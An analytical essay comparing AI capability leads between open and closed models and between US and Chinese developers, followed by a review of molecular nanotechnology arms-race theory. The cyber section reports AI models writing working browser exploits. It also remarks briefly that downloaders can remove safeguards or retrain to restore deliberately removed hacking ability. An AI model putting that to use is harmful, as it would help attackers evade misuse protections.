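A huge budget doesn't guarantee that a company will keep up. In November, Artificial Analysis gave Meta's Muse Wonder 44 points, slightly less than the 46 scored by the best Chinese open-weight model. Meta also has a stronger version.

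### Open-weight and closed models

Epoch AI has also measured how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters secret. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent date when the leading model was not clearly better. The lag averaged four months when a statistical tie counted as catching up, and six months when the open-weight model had to score higher.

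The average gap was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. At 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take about seven months, so the stricter figure of six months seems closer to what people usually mean by catching up. An earlier Epoch AI study, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average lag of three months and a gap of 7 points.

The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka used a different method in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). According to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, he took the date a developer published a model's parameters, then found when the public could first use a closed model that scored at least as high.

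| Open-weight model | Published | Days behind |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 |

Raschka takes his scores from a fixed version of Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, because the firm keeps changing the tests in its main index. On the main index, the best open-weight models were six points behind GPT-5.5 in April 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). By late November, the gap to Fable 5.2 was 19 points. The two gaps are not directly comparable, because the later version of the index uses different and harder tests.

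A model's lag is also shortest on the day it is released. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after Fable 5.1 came out. On 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, with 337 points to Fable 5.2's 368. By then Fable 5.1 had been out for 93 days. Moonshot's next flagship may not arrive until the middle of 2027. If nobody published a better open-weight model before then, the lag would reach about ten months.

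The choice of tests can double the measured lag. The software developer yaroslavvb used the main Artificial Analysis index in *How far behind is open-source AI?* and found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model from June 2026, was 3.4 months behind. In Epoch's scores, the first closed model to do as well as GLM-5.2 was Gemini 3 Pro, released seven months earlier.

Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, used METR's data on how long a task AI models can complete to estimate that open-weight models lag closed ones by 4.4 months. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that, by Mozilla's calculation, the task length doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open-weight models would overtake closed ones in less than a year. That seems unlikely, and small errors in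 either rate would change the date a lot. Mozilla also campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer described the report as partly advocacy.

The gap between open and closed models narrowed from 2024 to early 2025 and has since widened. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports Mozilla's finding that closed models led across leading tests by 8 percentage points in January 2024, half a point in August 2024, almost nothing in February 2025 and 3.3 points in mid-2026. Another analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, also finds that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek published R1.

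Yaroslavvb, by contrast, finds the widest gap on record, 9.8 months, in December 2024. Both findings can be right, because DeepSeek's V3 lagged by 9.8 months and its R1 came out 25 days later. Because there are so few leading open-weight models, one release can change the gap by months. Most measures suggest that the gap narrowed during 2024, then widened again after R1. Moonshot's two releases in the second half of 2026 narrowed it once more, but there is no steady trend towards either parity or a long lead.

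### American and Chinese developers

The gap between the United States and China has followed a similar path, since most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. In January 2025, DeepSeek-R1 scored 3 points lower on Epoch's index than OpenAI's o1, which was 34 days older. By the middle of 2026, the best Chinese model on the index was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, which isn't open-weight. It scored 153, a level Gemini 3 Pro had reached six months earlier, and was 8 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro.

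Moonshot's Kimi K3 then closed much of this gap in July. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, judged that K3 had brought open models closer to the best closed ones than at any time since R1. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) counted K3's wins on 35 tests for which Moonshot had published results. K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, but Claude Fable 5 on only 12. Moonshot chose these tests, so they may favour its model, though K3 also came third on the Artificial Analysis index.

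By Raschka's measure, K3.1 Pro reduced the Chinese lag to about two months. Distillation may have helped Chinese companies catch up, while chip controls have probably slowed them down, so we can't tell from the lag how far behind they would be without either.

China's position also depends a good deal on one company. Artificial Analysis' *オープンウェイトモデルの比較* gives these scores for open-weight models in late November:

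| Model | Developer's country | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 46 |
| Tencent Hy4 | China | 35 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | China | 33 |
| GLM-5.3 | China | 32 |
| Inkling 2 Small | United States | 31 |
| Mistral Large 4 | France | 26 |

Moonshot is 11 points ahead of the next Chinese developer in the table. If Moonshot lost access to computing power or stopped publishing its models, the best open-weight model would suddenly be much worse. France, which has one of the few serious AI developers outside the two leading countries, is 20 points behind Moonshot and 39 behind Anthropic.

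### Claude Mythos Preview and hacking

Companies whose models have similar overall scores can still be far apart in one important ability. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organizations access so that they could make their software more secure.

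Two months later, Epoch reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and concluded that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at turning known software flaws into working attacks. It was unclear whether Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws in practice.

A model on trend would have reached Mythos Preview's level around November 2026. But Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on 9 June, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. By September, OpenAI had a strong competitor, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test. A perfect score can't measure ability beyond the test's hardest tasks, but it suggests that OpenAI came close to Mythos Preview within about five months.

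Open-weight models came close a month or two later. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could write working attacks on Firefox for roughly $1,000 each, according to a report published on 29 October and listed on its *Open-weight models*. GLM-5.3 worked from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. Having the fixes made the task easier than attacking a program with no known flaws, but Mythos Preview had stood out for the same ability to turn a known flaw into an attack.

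Open-weight models are also fairly good at finding flaws. In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini gave eight models the same tools and asked them to find 15 flaws that the developers of a web application had recently fixed. The best closed models did only slightly better. The application was small, and the test came from a security company that wants to depend less on closed models, so this is weaker evidence than Epoch's.

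Moonshot tried to limit misuse of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing it. According to The Next Web, the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement, presumably because much of what makes a model good at programming also makes it good at hacking. Anyone who downloads the model could also try to restore the lost ability by training it on similar material.

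These results come from different tests, so they don't show exactly when any of these models caught up with Mythos Preview. They suggest that it led its nearest rival by about five months and open-weight models by six or seven. By then the leading developers had newer models. In November OpenAI was offering GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security customers, and PYMNTS reports that the model had found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox during testing.

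Anthropic used its lead to help defenders. A less cautious owner could have done serious harm in those months, but breaking into a browser or a web application is a long way from disabling a country's armed forces.

### What it costs to follow

Falling costs make it easier for rivals to catch up. Epoch estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given test score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a rival four months behind the leader would pay less than half as much for the same result.

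Some costs have fallen much faster. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, or 750 times less. Mozilla found that the price of GPT-4-level performance fell more slowly, from $20 to $0.40 per million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) over three years, which is less than fourfold a year. The rates may differ partly because the price of a token doesn't reflect how many tokens a model needs to solve a problem.

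The leaders also cut their own costs. Artificial Analysis found in November that GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's cheaper new model, matched GPT-6 Astra's overall score at about 15% of the cost per task. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work at about 5% of the cost. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Astra was scored on 122 tasks and Fable on only 113. But if the claim is even roughly right, the two companies' equal scores on Epoch's index don't reflect a large difference in how much work each could do for the same money.

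These are the costs of using a model, and building a new flagship still takes a great deal of computing power. Running one can also be expensive. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla's setup for Kimi K3 needs at least 64 AI chips. The best open-weight model that fits on a single server scored 10 points lower than the top one, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points lower. Many people therefore couldn't run the best open-weight model themselves, even though they are free to download it, and would have to rent it from someone who could.

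Cheap models attract many users but bring in less money. Eight of the ten most heavily used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were open-weight in August 2026. But the Linux Foundation found that closed models earned 96% of the revenue there between May and September 2025. If that pattern has continued, the leaders still collect most of the money that could pay for the next generation of models.

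### What the gaps leave out

All of these measurements compare models that outsiders can test. Epoch warns that leading companies don't always release their best ones, and Anthropic was holding some back during METR's study. If a leader withholds its best model for three months and a follower releases everything immediately, an apparent lead of four months is really seven. Followers may also have unreleased models, but a follower that needs customers and attention has less reason to hold them back.

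Developers can also make a model look better by training it for particular tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on nine public tests with results on eight private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. This suggests the usual estimates, which rely mainly on public tests, may make followers look several months closer than they are.

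The scores also don't reflect how many copies of a model its owner can run. A follower with a tenth of the leader's chips would need about 11 months to do as much work as the leader can do today at the same level of ability, even if its running costs fell 13-fold a year. It could therefore be two months behind in the quality of its best model but nearly a year behind in the amount of work it could get from AI. This matters most if AI does research or designs weapons, because a thousand copies can try many more ideas than a hundred.

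Two models with the same overall score may be good at different things. Mozilla found that open-weight models were about equal to closed ones at programming and following instructions, but worse at reasoning and long autonomous tasks. An army that wanted AI to run its logistics would care much more about the last two abilities than the first two.

The owner of a model can also use it in ways that customers can't. Fable 5 passes some requests about hacking to a weaker model, but Anthropic can run the same system without that safeguard. A foreign government that rents the best American model may therefore get less than its full ability in the areas that matter most in a conflict. If the government downloads a Chinese model instead, it can remove the safeguards, but the model's abilities are a few months behind and the government has to find the chips to run it.

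## What a lead in molecular nanotechnology would mean

Molecular manufacturing, if it worked, would end shortages of equipment such as AI chips, because its machines could build more machines. In *Engines of Creation*, the American engineer K. Eric Drexler (1986) proposed a device he called an assembler. Its arm, about a hundred atoms long, would follow coded instructions and hold reactive molecules in place so that they bonded exactly where its designers wanted. Living cells already contain molecular machines that build proteins from coded instructions, which Drexler takes as evidence that assemblers are possible.

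An assembler that could also process its own fuel, raw materials and instructions would be a replicator. Drexler assumes that the whole system would contain a billion atoms and could place a million atoms a second, about as fast as the quickest enzymes work. It would then copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. After ten hours, the first replicator working alone would have made 36 copies, but if every copy also made copies, there would be more than 68 billion.

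Building atom by atom would be hopelessly slow without machines that can copy themselves. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology estimates that a typical scanning probe microscope, which can move single atoms, weighs two kilograms and performs ten automated operations a second. If each operation placed one carbon atom, the microscope would need more than 20 million times the age of the universe to place its own weight in carbon.

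### Doubling from one kilogram

Drexler's figure of 17 minutes is for a microscopic machine copying itself in ideal conditions. According to Nanotechnology Now, proponents calculate that even a human-sized factory could copy itself in a few hours. The table shows how long one kilogram of machinery would take to grow at three speeds.

| Total mass | Doublings | Doubling every 1,000 seconds | Every 3 hours | Every day |
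|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 tonne | 10 | 3 hours | 30 hours | 10 days |
| 1,000 tonnes | 20 | 6 hours | 2.5 days | 20 days |
| 1 million tonnes | 30 | 8 hours | 4 days | 30 days |
| 1 billion tonnes | 40 | 11 hours | 5 days | 40 days |

A billion tonnes is about half the steel the world makes in a year. If machinery doubled every three hours, a rival that started one day late would have 1/256 as much machinery as the leader. If it doubled once a year, as Davidson estimates physical capital would just after AGI, the same delay would leave the rival only about 0.2% behind.

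Real growth would slow long before the bottom of the table. Suppose the machines are made of carbon taken from carbon dioxide in the air. Separating a kilogram of carbon takes at least 33 megajoules, so growing from 500 to 1,000 tonnes in three hours would take about 1.5 gigawatts, the output of a large nuclear reactor. Growing from 500 million to a billion tonnes in the same time would take nearly 80 times as much power as humanity uses. The machines could build solar panels, but a one-kilogram panel producing 60 watts on average would need more than six days to collect the energy for another kilogram of carbon.

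Materials would run short too. A thousand tonnes of carbon is all the carbon in about five cubic kilometres of air. Coal or natural gas would be a richer source, and using it would take less energy, but someone would have to deliver it. Heat is another limit. Drexler calculates that if assemblers built a slab one metre thick in a day, each square metre would give off enough heat to cook hundreds of steaks, and the heat might ruin the machinery. He suggests making small blocks in many places and then stacking them, which would spread the heat out.

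These limits would also make a lead brief. If two countries have similar supplies of energy and materials, a follower one day behind would reach the same ceiling one day later and catch up. The leader's 256-fold advantage would last only a few days, so the leader would have to use it almost at once.

### Designing before building

Past technological leaders usually needed years to turn an invention into a large number of weapons. Drexler thinks molecular manufacturing would remove much of this delay. Engineers understand the laws that govern ordinary matter well enough to design molecular machines on computers before anyone can build them. Once assemblers seemed close, companies and governments would compete to have designs ready, and years of quiet design work could then become hardware very suddenly.

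Designing ahead would help followers as well. A country that built its first assembler a month after the leader could already have a full set of weapon designs, or steal the leader's. It would then be a month behind, without years of design work still to do. Soldiers and commanders would still have to learn what the new weapons could do, unless the weapons were autonomous.

### The leading force

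Drexler expects whoever is ahead in these technologies, which he calls the leading force, to gain a temporary but overwhelming military advantage. He thinks that if the leading force were unsure of winning an arms race, it would probably use its strength to stop opponents from catching up.

He wanted the leading force to be an alliance of democracies, mainly because he thought the alternatives were worse. A ban in one country would hand the lead to another, perhaps a more repressive one. A worldwide ban would be almost impossible to verify, because ordinary biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps and dangerous replicators would be microscopic. Enforcing a ban by conquest would mean occupying countries with nuclear weapons. A balance of power would be unstable. Countries had survived being several years behind in older weapons, but with fast replicators, he warned, "a lag of a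 single day could be fatal".

Drexler also considered joint development with the Soviet Union. He thought this more practical than it sounds, since checking a ban would require each side to have just as much access to the other's laboratories. But if both sides had the weapons and neither had a defence, each would still fear that the other might strike first.

So Drexler recommends that the democracies keep a large enough lead to proceed carefully, and use the time to build "active shields", automated defences that would destroy dangerous replicators much as an immune system destroys germs. In the meantime the leading force could destroy its records of how it made the first assemblers. It could give other people assemblers that made only approved products, and let them experiment only in tiny sealed laboratories that would burn their contents if opened. Drexler says these measures would only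 delay independent development. He thinks only totalitarian policing could prevent it indefinitely, and that such policing would be about as dangerous as the replicators.

The plan depends on a rival believing that a country able to disarm it would choose not to. That is a lot to expect, and Drexler himself thinks the leading force might not tolerate competition. He accepts that the Soviet Union might have attacked if it had discovered a secret military programme, and hopes that openness and a promise to respect other governments' territory would be reassuring. The democracies might also split. Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects*, a chapter of a later book that Drexler co-wrote, describes a scenario in which Japan leads, Europe is resentful and the United States is hurrying to catch up.

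### Gubrud's unstable balance

Mark Gubrud (1997), in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, doubts that any country would get far enough ahead to dominate. Researchers in many countries were working on the early steps, and he thinks the cost of a lead rises steeply with its length. Even an all-out American project might therefore be only a few years ahead. Nuclear weapons would still deter an attack until the new technology was highly refined, and democratic leaders would probably be reluctant to start an unprovoked war.

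But he thinks a contest between equals would be very dangerous. Each generation of replicators that a country missed would roughly halve its number of weapons relative to its rival's. An advantage of a few to one might be enough for a successful surprise attack, so no country could safely wait once another had started. A country that knew it was slightly weaker would have a reason to start early and in secret.

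The danger would continue after both sides had used up their supplies. Huge numbers of small weapons would mingle in the oceans and in orbit, where neither side could exclude the other. An attacker could strike everywhere at once, before even a warning sent at the speed of light could reach the defender's other weapons. Submarines would have nowhere to hide, which would threaten a nuclear power's second strike. Gubrud also imagines insect-sized devices that creep into a country and disable its warheads. A country that feared this could build many more warheads, perhaps millions if it had replicators of its own.

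Gubrud describes the extreme case, in which a full build-up might take a day. He expects early systems to be slower and to need special facilities. If energy limits stretched the doubling time to a week, a country that noticed a build-up three days late would still have about three-quarters as many weapons as its rival, and some time to negotiate. The pressure to strike first depends at least as much on the doubling time as on who invented the technology.

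### Whether one authority should control it

Gubrud concludes that the world would eventually need a single global security system, though countries could keep their own laws and customs. He is more hopeful than Drexler about inspection. Finding one hidden laboratory may be impossible, but countries could let inspectors confirm that nobody was mass-producing weapons or preparing facilities to do so. The inspectors would have to be there all the time, because a country that expelled them might complete its build-up within days.

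Later writers also favoured some central control. In Kurzweil Library's *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003), Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology says some sort of international administration will probably be necessary. The longer text says a country with a temporary advantage would be tempted to strike first. The likely result would be either one power dominating the world and denying everyone else the technology, or a series of increasingly destructive wars. Once the weapons had spread, keeping them from guerrillas would require watching whole populations continuously.

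The spread of molecular nanotechnology could also weaken trade as a reason for peace. IEET's *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology* argues that countries able to make everything they need would trade less and have less reason to stay on good terms.

A body powerful enough to prevent all this could be dangerous too. In *Small Machines, Big Choices*, Treder and Phoenix say that international regulation may be needed, but they list oppressive world government among the technology's risks. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, has more recently proposed a decentralized version of his defences, which it calls "Multipolar Active Shields".

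### Smalley's objections

All of this assumes that molecular manufacturing is possible. Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, thought it wasn't. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces an exchange of letters between the two men.

Smalley argued that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms near a reaction, and that the fingers would be too fat to fit and atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. He said an assembler would position whole reactive molecules, as enzymes do, and that neighbouring atoms in these molecules already hold each other in place.

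Smalley answered that enzymes work in water and can't make silicon, steel or most other materials used in modern technology. Drexler said he meant a factory with computers, conveyor belts and positioning devices, but no water, enzymes or free-roaming replicators. The factory would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping molecules apart until they were in the right position. If a reaction still gave the wrong product, engineers would change the conditions or choose another target.

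In his last letter, Smalley said that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction, and that very few reactions would work reliably this way. This was his best point, because Drexler had calculations but few experiments. However, Smalley had no experiments showing that the number of reliable reactions must stay small.

Three years later, *A Matter of Size* (2006), a report by the National Research Council of the American National Academies, found that the proposals used accepted science but that many of the key ideas had not been demonstrated. It compared them to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space travel by rocket, which came 54 years before the first satellite. The committee concluded that nobody could reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such systems would be, or what they could make, and recommended funding experiments.

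### What researchers could build by 2026

Some of those experiments now exist. CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company, moves a flat silicon chip over tall molecules standing on another piece of silicon. This reverses the usual microscope arrangement, in which a sharp metal tip moves over a flat surface. Each molecule serves as a probe for imaging the chip and as a tool for adding atoms to it or removing them.

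In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) used this method to place pairs of carbon atoms at chosen points. They covered the chip with hydrogen and removed single hydrogen atoms where they wanted carbon to attach. Then they pressed a tool against the spot and pulled it away, leaving the tool's two carbon atoms behind. This worked in 184 of 197 attempts (93%). They made an X-shaped pattern of 18 carbon atoms, and formed four-atom chains by adding a second pair to some of the pairs they had already placed.

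Results depend heavily on the choice of conditions. In the company's second paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) found that a similar tool, used on bare silicon, left its carbon behind only 54% of the time and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. They then designed a tool for removing silicon by replacing a germanium atom with carbon and shortening the legs. It succeeded in all 163 attempts, 100 at 77 kelvin (−196 °C) and the rest at 4 kelvin. They used it to remove about ten atoms in a row, and could pick up a stray atom left by an earlier step.

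These results count against Smalley's claim that precise chemistry needs something like an enzyme in a liquid, since the reactions took place on dry surfaces in a vacuum. They also support Drexler's reply that engineers could get the right product by changing the conditions. But the list of reliable reactions is still short, as Smalley predicted. *Mechanosynthesis*, a review of the papers, notes that a four-atom chain is a long way from a diamond lattice.

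Drexler's replicator would have a billion atoms, more than 50 million times as many as the X. If each step succeeds 93% of the time, the chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake is about one in a thousand, so a large structure would need far better accuracy or a dependable way to correct errors. Every tool also has to be made by ordinary chemistry, and nobody has built an assembler, let alone one that copies itself. Kosal writes in *Military Applications of Nanotechnology* that the idea of nanotechnology weapons transforming world politics "remains to be realized", and that is still true.

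### How it would spread compared with AI

A design for a molecular factory would be a file that could be stolen, like a trained AI model. A thief can run the model on chips that are already for sale, but the design would be useless to anyone without an assembler. This would protect the leader at first. But a rival that obtained even one working replicator could make as many more as its supplies allowed, whereas a stolen AI model can't make the chips it runs on.

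The best AI depends on chips that only a few companies can make. CBN's work requires a specialized microscope, a very good vacuum, extreme cold and custom-made molecules. Many university laboratories have similar microscopes, so the tacit knowledge of how to make the method work is probably scarcer than the equipment. A mature molecular factory would depend even less on things a leader could withhold, because carbon is everywhere, and inspectors would have no scarce material like plutonium to track.

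Training a leading AI model takes a huge data centre that satellites can see. Research on assemblers could fit inside an ordinary building, so a rival might not know how close the research was to success. Large-scale production would be easier to notice, because a factory using gigawatts of power would have to get rid of the heat, but by then the rival might have only days to respond.

Rivals could therefore struggle to get an assembler at first, but once any of them had one, further spread could be extremely hard to stop. A leader that understood this would have a stronger reason to act against rivals early than a leader in AI would, because the AI leader can expect chip shortages to slow its followers even after a theft.

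### AI as a route to assemblers

Drexler and Gubrud both expect AI to speed up molecular engineering. Drexler imagines automated engineers that work a million times faster than people. If the leading force alone had them, it would do a million years' worth of design work in one year. Gubrud thinks that human-level AI could enormously speed up the development of the first molecular systems, and that those systems could then build far more powerful computers for AI.

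Faster design alone wouldn't produce an assembler. AI could suggest better molecules and help interpret microscope images, but a leader would also need laboratories to test those ideas.

Gubrud thought the order in which assemblers and advanced AI arrived would matter a great deal. If assemblers came first, the world might have time to understand what they could do, but if they came after advanced AI, the step from the first working assembler to mass production could be too fast to control. By 2026 AI could do much of the work of writing software and proving theorems, while the most advanced atomic construction was a pattern of a few carbon atoms. If anyone does build an assembler, it now looks much more likely to come after advanced AI, which is the more dangerous order.
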